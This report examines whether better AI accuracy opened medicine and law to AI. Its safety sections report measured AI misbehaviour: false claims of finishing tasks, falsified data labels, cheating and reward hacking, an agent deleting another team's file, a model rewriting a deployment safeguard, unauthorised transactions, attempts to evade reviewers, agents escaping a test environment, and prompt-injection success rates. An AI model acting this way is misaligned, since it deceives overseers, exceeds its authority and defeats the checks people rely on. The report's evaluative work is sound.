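According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra resisted 99.79% of planted instructions in the company's automated tests, up from 96.23%. The failure rate fell by a factor of about 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI used the same automated attacker, GPT-Red, to train Astra and to run these tests, so training against that attacker may have raised Astra's score.

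Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran an outside check using 1,810 attacks from its public competitions. It estimated that the chance of at least one of 15 attempts succeeding in a given scenario was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, and 8.5% for Astra. The improvement is smaller than in OpenAI's own test but still large.

The second result matters more to a hospital, because attackers can usually try again. If attempts were independent, a defence that stops 99.4% of them would let at least one of 15 through about 9% of the time. The attacks also dated from the first months of 2026, before Astra's release, and attackers who study Astra itself may find better ones.

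These gains fit the prediction from 2024. Capability alone had not made models harder to attack, but training against attacks did. OpenAI also reports progress against jailbreaks, including some from an attacker it had kept out of training. Resistance varies between developers' models. On Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, jailbreaks seeking help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of succeeding in one attempt against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

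### Knowing the truth and stating it

The MASK benchmark distinguishes lies from mistakes by comparing a model's statements with its beliefs. Suppose a model answers, when asked neutrally, that two drugs are dangerous together, but tells a customer they are safe together after a pharmacy chain instructs it to promote both. More knowledge would not have prevented this lie, because the model already had the right answer. A falling hallucination rate is therefore weak evidence about honesty under pressure.

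Training models to be warmer can make them less truthful without making them less knowledgeable. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to give warmer responses. Error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks that included medical advice and questions about conspiracy theories. The warmer models also agreed more often with users' false beliefs, particularly when the user expressed sadness. Their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same, so a buyer who looked only at those scores would have missed the loss of reliability.

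In tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was more accurate than GPT-5.4 but less honest. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that its individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's in conversations where users had flagged factual errors. The share of responses with any error fell by only 3%, because GPT-5.5 made more claims per response. But when Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, the model falsely claimed to have finished it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex.

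That result comes from a single task, and Apollo found no deceptive actions on its other tests of this kind. Such a fault would still matter in a hospital, where an agent that falsely reports sending a referral may do more harm than one that reports the failure, because staff would have no reason to follow up.

GPT-6 Astra did much better on honesty tests than its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In programming tasks that OpenAI chose to provoke false reports, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When the search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often. The hallucination rate measured by Artificial Analysis also fell, from 92% for Sol to 51% for Astra, so this time factual reliability and honesty improved together. OpenAI used different tests for GPT-5.5 and Astra, so these results don't show whether Astra is more honest than GPT-5.4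 was.

In a simulated research task from Apollo's later tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be taking a test, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment (how well its aims match what its developers intend), because of this and because it had only three days for testing.

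### Cheating on assigned tasks

Developers train agents partly by rewarding them for reaching a measurable result. An agent can learn to produce the result without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. Gray Swan measures how often this happens in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent exceeded its authority by deleting a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

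A buyer's choice of model matters a great deal, because cheating rates differ widely. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates were all from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Claude Fable 5.2 allows a direct comparison between factual reliability and cheating. It rarely cheats, but it gives a false answer to more than half of the hard questions it does not get right. Comparisons across versions are looser. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have a hallucination rate of 4%, but the related model Neon cheated about twice as often as Fable 5.2. GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, but its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, cheated least of all.

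These examples suggest that a cautious answer to a factual question does not guarantee careful conduct on a task, but they cannot establish a general relationship. One exactly matched model is not enough to measure a correlation, and even with three, two unrelated rankings would agree perfectly one time in six. Differences in training methods between companies could also explain the whole pattern.

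The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for a trend in cheating as models became more capable and did not find one. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all the models examined sometimes broke the rules of cybersecurity exercises. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for five of them: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

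The three OpenAI models' cheating rates are too close to rank. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs. Allowing for sampling error alone, its true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 17%, a range that includes the results for both of its successors. AISI inferred that training methods affect this behaviour more than capability does, which is plausible but hard to confirm with five models from two companies.

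When asked about their conduct, the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some of this may reflect a misunderstanding of the rules. Even so, a supervisor cannot establish what an agent did from the agent's own account alone.

Gray Swan's scenarios involve ordinary office and computer work. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays the argument that such cheating is a warning about high-stakes settings. Anthropic research described in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on Gray Swan's results, gives this argument some support. In that research, models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. It is less safe to infer that a model that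 rarely cheats on office tasks will also behave well in high-stakes settings, since it might still cheat when a medical task is harder or its instructions leave more room for interpretation.

### Keeping agents within their limits

In July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. This is the most serious known failure of control among these cases, though it did not happen in a hospital or court. OpenAI then built new tests of whether a model stays within limits, and tightened its security.

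OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned and more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. The more detailed system card reports the following limits, most of them observed in situations that OpenAI designed to tempt the model.

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal by an automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
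| Looked for a way round a warning or a denial of access | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unauthorised or harmful outcome in office work, without rules on when to ask | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with rules on when to ask | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Received a flag for serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The test in the last row is the closest to ordinary use. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents and used a monitoring model to look for misconduct. The monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. In one of Astra's cases, a user had asked for an emergency change to a live service. A safeguard allowed such changes only from the main copy of the code, so the model rewrote the safeguard to permit an exception. This brought the user closer to the requested result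 but removed a check that the organisation had put there on purpose.

The system around a model can prevent many bad outcomes in office work. In tests, instructions on when to seek approval cut Sol's rate of bad outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. The same instructions helped Astra little, because OpenAI had already trained it to take care with consequential actions. Even with the instructions, Astra made an unauthorised transaction in 4.3% of the tests for that fault. These tests are deliberately difficult, so the rate in everyday use would presumably be lower, but a hospital that let an agent order supplies would still want a spending limit outside the model.

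Explicit rules reduce cheating, but the effect varies by model. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% with no warning to 8.5% with a list of forbidden actions and a threat of automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more with a warning than without one.

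AISI found a similar effect when it tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises. When the rules did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the rules excluded the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). A hospital can prohibit only the actions it thinks of, and it depends on the model's judgement for the rest. The difference between the two rates suggests how much weaker that judgement can be than an explicit rule. Astra often considered that the exercise might be a simulation, so the figures may overstate how often it would act this way against real targets.

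These results bear on a dispute about whether good behaviour carries over from training to new situations. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's results are partly evidence against this. Astra improved on the tests of refusals and warnings, which OpenAI created after it had finished training the model, and on the test with planted targets, though OpenAI had not trained it on targets like those. But Astra attacked outside targets in AISI's exercises, so the improvement carried over to some new situations and not to others.

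*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that fewer flags in everyday tasks do not show that a model is better aligned in general, and criticises both OpenAI and Anthropic for drawing that conclusion. The objection is strongest for rare disasters. A model could behave well in 50,000 routine tasks and badly in the one situation where it had both the means and a reason to cause great harm. Counts from routine work are much more useful for a hospital's ordinary concerns, such as unauthorised orders and disclosed records.

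METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

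More capable models tend to state fewer falsehoods, but if limited capability keeps the risk of catastrophe low, as METR reasoned, further progress will weaken that protection. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the change. Its review does not estimate how often a model would exceed its authority in a clinic, where a far less capable model could cause harm.

### Comparing the rates of progress

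GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra offer the fairest comparison of pace, because testers have measured several properties in both. Artificial Analysis found that the hallucination rate fell by a factor of 1.8 from Sol to Astra. The success rate of hidden instructions in Gray Swan's tests fell by a factor of 3.2, attempts to get round warnings by 3.4, false reports about programming by 4, and serious flags in coding work by 2.1. On these measures, the other properties improved at least as fast as factual reliability.

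That rate is a poor basis for predicting future progress. Sol started from a poor position, and the LessWrong author judged it a lot worse than Anthropic's Opus and Fable models at resisting hidden instructions and avoiding destructive actions. OpenAI was also responding to a public failure, so part of Astra's improvement came from fixing faults that competitors had already reduced. An earlier release that year, GPT-5.5, had become more accurate but made more false claims about finishing an impossible task.

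The evidence of a lag is strongest for consistency, because the Princeton researchers used the same metrics on two years of models and found little improvement. They suggest that developers have not yet made consistency an explicit training goal, unlike calibration and rule-following, which have improved noticeably. If so, consistency could rise quickly once developers train for it, as resistance to hidden instructions did. Their results also indicate that larger models are often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to approach a task, so increasing model size alone may not help.

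Controllability is the hardest property to judge. The tests above measure whether a model obeys a refusal, a warning or a rule, but not whether a nurse would notice an agent's mistake and could stop the agent in time and undo its actions. Those outcomes depend on the software, the staff and the workload as well as the model, and a developer cannot measure them before a hospital installs the system.

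Most of the tests also come from programming, office work and cybersecurity, where developers can build realistic simulations cheaply. A model that stays within its limits in a code repository may not do so in a pharmacy. Lindsey's observation about narrow contexts is a reason to repeat the tests in settings like pharmacies before assuming the gains carry over.

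## Did better accuracy open medicine to AI?

Medicine has good records for testing the four links. The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, has surveyed physicians about AI three times since 2023. Researchers have counted errors in tools that hospitals already use, and Utah has published the terms on which it lets AI prescribe. These records suggest that most physicians began using AI for reading and paperwork while its errors were still common. Accuracy matters more in the rules for software that prescribes on its own.

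### How many physicians use AI

The AMA's headline figures for physicians' use of AI are 38% in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 81% in 2026. Its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, describes all 81% as users. The full report, *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), divides them into 72% who named at least one way they use AI in their practice and 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered. The 66% for 2024 also combines 48% who named a use and 18% who were unsure. The 2023 survey did not offer the "unsure" answer.

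The more comparable series is therefore the share of physicians who named a use, which puts most of the growth later than the headlines do. That share rose by about a quarter between summer 2023 and autumn 2024, from 38% to 48%, while *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI* (Henry, 2025) reported a 78% rise over the same period. The share then rose by half, to 72%, in the next 15 months or so.

Only 1,342 of the 1,692 physicians in the 2026 survey answered the question about use, so sampling error is about two percentage points either way. Other uncertainties are probably larger. Participation was voluntary, and physicians interested in AI may be more willing to fill in a survey about it. The AMA also lengthened its list of uses from 15 to 17 and counted partly completed surveys for the first time.

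### Reading and writing came first

Physicians mainly use AI to summarise what others have written and to draft what they have to write themselves.

| Use of AI | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 6% | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 14% | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 13% | 21% | 28% |
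| Summaries of patients' charts | 8% | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | – | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 11% | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 11% | 12% | 17% |

Most of these uses produce a draft or summary that a physician can check before acting on it, so they count as assisted use. The AMA did not ask how carefully physicians check.

The association closed its latest survey on 2 February 2026, before the largest gains in factual reliability. By then, 72% of physicians were already using AI, so the cautious models that appeared later in 2026 cannot be the reason. Models had improved since 2023, though, and those earlier gains may have contributed to this use.

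Among medical uses of AI, summarizing research is the one most likely to have grown because of better accuracy. Its use tripled between autumn 2024 and January 2026. Physicians can get summaries from tools such as OpenEvidence, which searches published studies and cites them, so the answers depend less on what a model learned in training. In April 2026 the Mount Sinai health system in New York began giving OpenEvidence to its physicians, nurses and pharmacists. HLTH's *Mount Sinai and OpenEvidence Integrate AI Clinical Decision Support into Epic EHR* (2026) presents relying on peer-reviewed literature and clinical guidelines as a way to reduce risk.

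But informal use came first. Isaac Kohane, who chairs biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School, told an audience at Mount Sinai in December 2025 that many doctors were already using such tools "without visibility or oversight by health care systems". Reliable citations may have persuaded the hospital, or it may have wanted some control over tools its staff were already using.

Physicians' use of AI for help with diagnosis grew more slowly than any other use with figures for all three years. A false answer in diagnosis can do direct harm, so we would expect slow growth if doubts about accuracy were holding physicians back. We would also expect it if they feared lawsuits or saw diagnosis as their own job.

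### Errors in the tools that hospitals already use

Many hospitals never had to decide whether a model was accurate enough, because it arrived with their records software. IdemLabs' *Activated Not Audited* (2026) cites American Hospital Association data in which 80% of US hospitals using AI had models supplied by the company that runs their electronic records. Hospitals did not select most of these features separately. One supplier, athenahealth, distributes them in routine updates at no extra cost. IdemLabs sells audits, so it has an interest in showing that hospitals skip them, but distribution through records software would explain how use could spread without anyone being convinced that a tool was accurate. Epic, another supplier, reported that clinicians were using its summary tool Art Insights more than 16 million times a month by February 2026, according to Heymann (2026).

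The models inside these products can also be much older than those on the leaderboards, and a hospital using an older model doesn't benefit from a new one's accuracy until someone makes the switch. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an Epic summary tool at UC San Diego Health that ran on the original GPT-4, from March 2023. That model could handle only 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, of input and output combined.

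In a system of seven hospitals, Bodanki and colleagues (2026) evaluated one of these products, Epic's IP Insights, which summarises patients' records. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), they collected 706 summaries and built an AI detector that split each one into single facts and flagged hallucinations. They developed the detector on 30 summaries and compared it with physicians' judgements on five more, where the two agreed on 97% of 295 facts. In the remaining 671 summaries, the detector flagged 11.79% of 40,452 facts as hallucinations, or about seven of the 60 facts in an average summary.

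The detector disagreed with physicians on about 3% of facts. If all of those were false alarms, the true rate would be nearer 9%, and if all were misses, it would be nearer 15%. Five summaries are also a small sample for checking a detector. Yesil Science calls the flagged facts fabricated, but the count does not show how many could have changed a patient's treatment.

IP Insights used an average of 5.8% of the available notes. Hospital notes are repetitive, so the tool did not necessarily miss 94% of what mattered. Still, omissions are harder to catch than false statements. A doctor who reads that a patient takes warfarin can look for the prescription, but nothing in the summary would prompt the doctor to look for an allergy it left out. The tool was also inconsistent. When it summarised the same material twice, only 37.9% of the 385 pairs of summaries had the same meaning.

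Error rates below 1% on Vectara's test are compatible with these results, because the test involves summarising a single short document. A patient's record may contain hundreds of notes by different people, some of them out of date, and the software first has to choose which to read. A hospital therefore cannot use the reported gains in summarising to work out how often its own product makes mistakes.

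In Bodanki and colleagues' survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use, but only 46.1% used it frequently and only 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little verification. Yesil Science takes this as a sign of scepticism. It could equally cause concern, because nearly half of the clinicians were comfortable doing little to check a tool that may get about one fact in eight wrong.

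Other researchers have found far fewer errors in clinical notes. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari and colleagues had clinicians examine 12,999 sentences from 18 experimental set-ups. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that 1.47% of the sentences contained hallucinations and that the omission rate was 3.45%. The clinicians judged 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment, or about one sentence in 155. If these serious hallucinations fell at random, a 30-sentence note would have about an 18% chance of containing at least one.

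Doctors' notes also contain errors, so the fairest test compares AI's notes with theirs. *Evaluating hospital course summarization* compared AI and physician summaries of patients' hospital stays. The AI summaries needed less editing to approach a set standard of quality, and the two had similar overall scores. But the AI summaries contained more confabulations, or invented content. A hospital could reasonably adopt such a tool to save time and accept that someone has to remove the invented content.

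In a ten-week pilot at Stanford Health Care, 11 hospital physicians received AI drafts of these accounts overnight and could use, edit or ignore them. According to epocrates, Grolleau and colleagues concluded that such a system may carry minimal safety risk and may reduce burnout, even when it saves little time. The safety results came from the physicians' reports, so they would not include any errors the physicians missed.

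Evidence is thinnest on AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the visit note. *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review in *The Lancet Digital Health* of 52 studies published between 2023 and 2026. Only four were randomised controlled trials. Clinicians were consistently satisfied, but few researchers formally checked the notes for accuracy. Those who did found substantial error rates and recurring omissions. Hardly any health system tracked errors or graded the harm they caused.

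An Edinburgh team found a similar gap. They screened 1,333 search results on how clinics introduce AI scribes and kept 27 articles, 13 of them empirical studies (Medical Economics, 2026). Many health systems adopted scribes without first establishing how accurate they were, though this does not show that the notes are dangerous.

### What physicians say would raise their trust

The AMA asked physicians how much each of 21 factors mattered for adopting AI. Validation of safety and efficacy by a trusted body, with continued monitoring, was important to 88%, and privacy assurances to 86%. Fewer cared whether leaders in their practice or specialty recommended a tool (48%) or whether other physicians they knew were using it (44%).

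The 88% figure is the survey's best evidence that physicians worry about errors, because validating a tool's safety requires checking its accuracy. Yet many physicians were using AI before anyone had done that validation. They may want proof of accuracy without requiring it for low-risk work.

Physicians also ranked seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust. In 2026, clear rules on liability came top, ranked first by 31% of physicians, followed by monitoring after release and closer oversight of AI medical devices. In 2024, Henry reported that 47% had put increased oversight first. The 2026 list split oversight into several options, so the change does not show that physicians care less about it.

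Among physicians, 71% worried about privacy when a tool came from outside their institution, and 42% did when the institution provided it. More accurate answers would not protect patients' data. Greater accuracy would make lawsuits rarer, but it would not settle who pays when something goes wrong.

Scribes and record summaries spread while their errors were common or unmeasured, and many arrived through software that hospitals already had, so factual error was not the main limit on most assisted use. Accuracy may have mattered for research summaries, where tools that cite their sources became popular, and inaccuracy may still be limiting the use of AI to help with diagnosis. Accuracy probably also affects how much physicians use a tool once they have it, as the lukewarm response to IP Insights suggests.

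### Utah's prescribing pilots

Of the medical uses of AI, prescribing without a physician is the one that better accuracy is most likely to have made possible, because no physician catches a mistake before it reaches the pharmacy. Utah's agreement with Doctronic, signed in October 2025, is meant to lead to prescribing of this kind.

The law was an obstacle however accurate the software was. Under the agreement, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's licensing division promised not to enforce certain rules on unlawful conduct when Doctronic's AI authorises a renewal. The promise also protects clinicians who merely lend their names to these prescriptions. In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, Zach Boyd, the AI office's director, calls the boundaries of medical work "kind of sacred and legally defined"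 and describes redrawing them as his department's core expertise.

Accuracy was part of the company's case for that relief. Besides the 99.2% agreement on treatment plans, Doctronic told the state that its leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of the 500 urgent-care consultations. Experts who reviewed the mismatches judged Doctronic's performance better in 36.1% of them. Matt Pavelle, the company's chief executive, co-wrote the study. The study tested how well the system worked out what was wrong with new patients, which is a different task from deciding whether an existing patient should stay on a drug. Doctronic separately argued that renewals deserve lighter regulation because they carry less risk.

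In April 2026, members of the medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused because a licensed physician was still approving every renewal. The department was relying on human control, which did not depend on the software's accuracy. But it also said this control would loosen. Once the pilot has shown consistent safety, physicians will review renewals soon after the software issues them, and if the results remain good, they will check only a random sample.

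In October 2026 Utah went further and let software from another company, Nolla Health, issue first prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three similar stages of review, set out below. The figures of 250 and 10% for Doctronic come from *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an account by the law firm Dinsmore that applies the threshold to each drug class separately.

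| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI may prescribe | Renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for chronic conditions | New prescriptions from a short list of acne treatments applied to the skin |
| Physician approves each prescription first | First 250 renewals in each drug class | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews each prescription afterwards | Until the state judges the system safe | Up to the 500th patient |
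| Physician checks a sample | About 10% | Weekly |

Under the definitions used here, Nolla's software moves from assisted to autonomous use after the 100th patient. A physician still reviews the next 400 cases, but only after the prescription has taken effect. The physician can then correct a treatment that lasts for months, but may be too late to prevent an allergic reaction to the first dose.

### What 100 and 500 patients can show

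The thresholds are numbers of patients, so their value depends on what the reviewers find. If physicians see no serious error in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 cases without a serious error, that limit falls to 0.6%. Software that makes a serious error in one case in 100 has a 37% chance of getting through the first 100 patients without one, and less than a 1% chance of getting through 500.

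The thresholds are much better at detecting common errors than rare ones. A fault that seriously harms one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing among 500 patients. Acne creams rarely do serious harm, so Utah could reasonably accept that uncertainty for Nolla, but it would be much harder to accept for a blood thinner. Doctronic's threshold is more demanding in that it requires 250 renewals for each drug class, which matters because safe renewals of one kind of drug reveal little about another.

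Agreement between the software and a physician is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. Most renewal requests are probably reasonable. If physicians would approve 95% of them, a program that approved everything would agree with physicians 95% of the time and be useless as a safeguard. Utah partly addresses this by requiring Doctronic to report agreement separately for approvals and denials. It also has each disagreement assessed for risk, so a dangerous approval counts for more than an overcautious refusal. Even so, a physician who sees the software's recommendation before deciding may agree too readily.

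### Testing resistance to manipulation

The thresholds barely test how the software responds to someone trying to deceive it. Most of the first 100 acne patients will want their acne treated and will describe it honestly. A physician can confirm that they received suitable creams without learning what the software would do if a patient lied or typed instructions meant to override its rules.

The state says that several medical professionals reviewed the renewal pilot's system before launch and that many of their suggestions became part of the design. In its letter to the medical board, the state describes this review and the resulting safeguards but does not mention deliberate attacks on the software. After the launch, it published an account of an outside team's attacks, which had found potential vulnerabilities. The published evidence therefore does not show that resistance to manipulation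 was a condition for starting the pilot, and the letter does not list it as a condition for moving to the next phase.

The acne agreement, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), requires Nolla to follow the testing protocols in its proposal and to plan for identified and potential risks. Its cybersecurity terms cover data leaks, separate systems for testing, and checks for software tampering. These terms guard against intruders but offer little protection against a patient who manipulates the model through ordinary conversation, and they are not evidence that anyone tried such manipulation before launch.

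The harm from such tricks may be small, since both companies can prescribe only from fixed lists, and Doctronic's list excludes controlled substances. A dishonest patient can mislead a human doctor on a video call too. Pharmacists and patients can ask for a physician to review a renewal, and Doctronic's software must pass conflicting information to a physician.

Honest patients can also give wrong information, for instance by forgetting to mention a drug they take. The software could catch some of these mistakes if it had access to their health records. In May, when the renewal pilot was already running, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require such access. The office compared Doctronic to clinicians, who also often renew prescriptions with incomplete information.

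Utah tightened one safeguard between the two agreements. Nolla may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by its AI's output. The main terms of Doctronic's earlier agreement preserve patients' right to sue but don't explicitly ban such disclaimers. The newer rule gives Nolla a financial reason to look for weaknesses in its AI that the state has not asked about.

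### The cost of waiting

Human doctors also make mistakes, and some of those mistakes would continue if better software were delayed. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) provides the strongest evidence for this argument. Generalist physicians and Microsoft's MAI-DxO system worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

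The emergency result matters more for estimating the harm from delay because emergency cases are far more common. It amounts to 33 more correct diagnoses per 100 patients. If one in 100 of the patients whom only the doctors misdiagnosed died as a result, a delay affecting a million patients would lead to 3,300 deaths. Delay could still cause many deaths even if the advantage were much smaller in practice.

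The benefit of AI would probably be smaller in real care than in the simulation, where the answers and test results come from a prepared case. A real patient may be confused, leave out a symptom or get worse while waiting for a scan. Real doctors can examine the patient, call a specialist, or send someone home with advice to return if the pain moves. The physicians' score of 47% on typical emergency cases suggests that the simulation removed some of the help they normally rely on. The study also measured diagnosis, and a correct diagnosis saves a life only if the right treatment follows in time.

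These results support assisted use more directly than autonomous use. A doctor who reads the system's diagnosis before deciding could gain much of the benefit if they can tell when to accept it. Autonomy adds most where patients cannot easily see a doctor. Doctronic noted in its proposal to Utah that all but five of the state's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of their area. Without AI, someone about to run out of a heart drug may not get the prescription renewed.

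### How far accuracy opens autonomous use

Suppliers still differ in how much they let AI do in hospital records, even with the more accurate models of late 2026. Heymann points out that OpenAI's connection to Epic's software, released on 1 September, can read a patient's record but cannot write a note or prepare an order. Rival products from Epic and Ambience can act on what they find. OpenAI may have left those functions out as a precaution, or it may not have built them yet. Either way, having some of the most accurate models did not immediately give the company a role in carrying out decisions.

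Accuracy has a more direct role in Utah, where staged reviews treat good agreement with physicians as a reason to stop requiring their approval. If Doctronic reaches the sampling stage on that basis, the first three links will hold for one narrow kind of use. In April 2026 it was still in the first stage. Doctronic also needed a legal waiver, so accuracy could be at most one of two constraints it had to overcome.

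The fourth link, that the other safety properties are inadequate for the use, is harder to establish for these pilots. The outside team's findings count against the renewal software, but the limits on what it may prescribe reduce the risk. The concern would be much stronger if Utah extended the same thresholds to more dangerous drugs without also requiring attack tests, because results from 500 honest patients would reveal almost nothing about how the software handles a dishonest one.

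## Did better accuracy open legal work to AI?

Hospitals rarely count the errors their AI tools make, but courts record some of the errors AI makes in legal work. When a brief cites a case that does not exist, the opposing lawyers or the judge may look for it, and the court often describes the mistake in a public decision. These decisions, along with surveys of the profession, suggest that lawyers adopted AI while it still often invented cases. Courts now penalize lawyers for citing invented cases, but the penalties do little about other kinds of AI error.

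### Early error rates

Dahl and colleagues (2024) asked language models questions about US court cases, and the models hallucinated between 58% and 88% of the time. The errors behind the lower figure ranged from non-existent cases to wrongly named authors, according to Social Science Space. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, later checked 300 of the models' statements about what a case had decided and found that only 42 were right.

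Companies that sell legal research tools offered retrieval as the remedy. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes.

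Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, reviewed how these companies advertised their products. He thought the main vendors were somewhat more cautious than the rest, but most overclaimed and eventually backtracked, according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026).

### Adoption came first

Many lawyers started using AI before these rates fell. BriefCatch's *Hallucinated Case Law* reports that AI adoption in law firms rose from 11% in 2023 to 30% in 2024. BriefCatch sells software to lawyers, so its figures deserve some caution, but later surveys also show heavy use. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a Law360 Pulse survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Students are probably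 keener on AI than senior partners, but most of those surveyed were already using it before the large accuracy gains of 2026.

Lawyers mainly use AI to research and draft faster, and people without a lawyer often use it because they can't get one. But Hicks reports that many law students worry about relying on AI and that Berkeley's law school bars it for most coursework.

Access also mattered in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that drew wide attention to invented citations. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database, the lawyers turned to ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. ChatGPT invented at least six decisions. When the court questioned them, the lawyers submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

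Fortune (2026) reported in May that fake citations had not slowed large firms' investment in AI. Courts have begun to use AI too. Stanford and Los Angeles County introduced AI tools that look for defects in default judgments, which are rulings against a party who never responded.

Accuracy may still have influenced which products lawyers bought, since vendors advertised tools as free of hallucinations. But the adoption of AI for research and drafting did not depend on eliminating factual errors, since so many lawyers adopted it for that work while errors were common.

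### Invented citations today

The best models now invent very few citations, but progress among free ones has been uneven. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight models, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and looked up more than 8,000 citations. GPT-3.5 invented about 25% of its citations. The best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, invented 1.23%, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57%.

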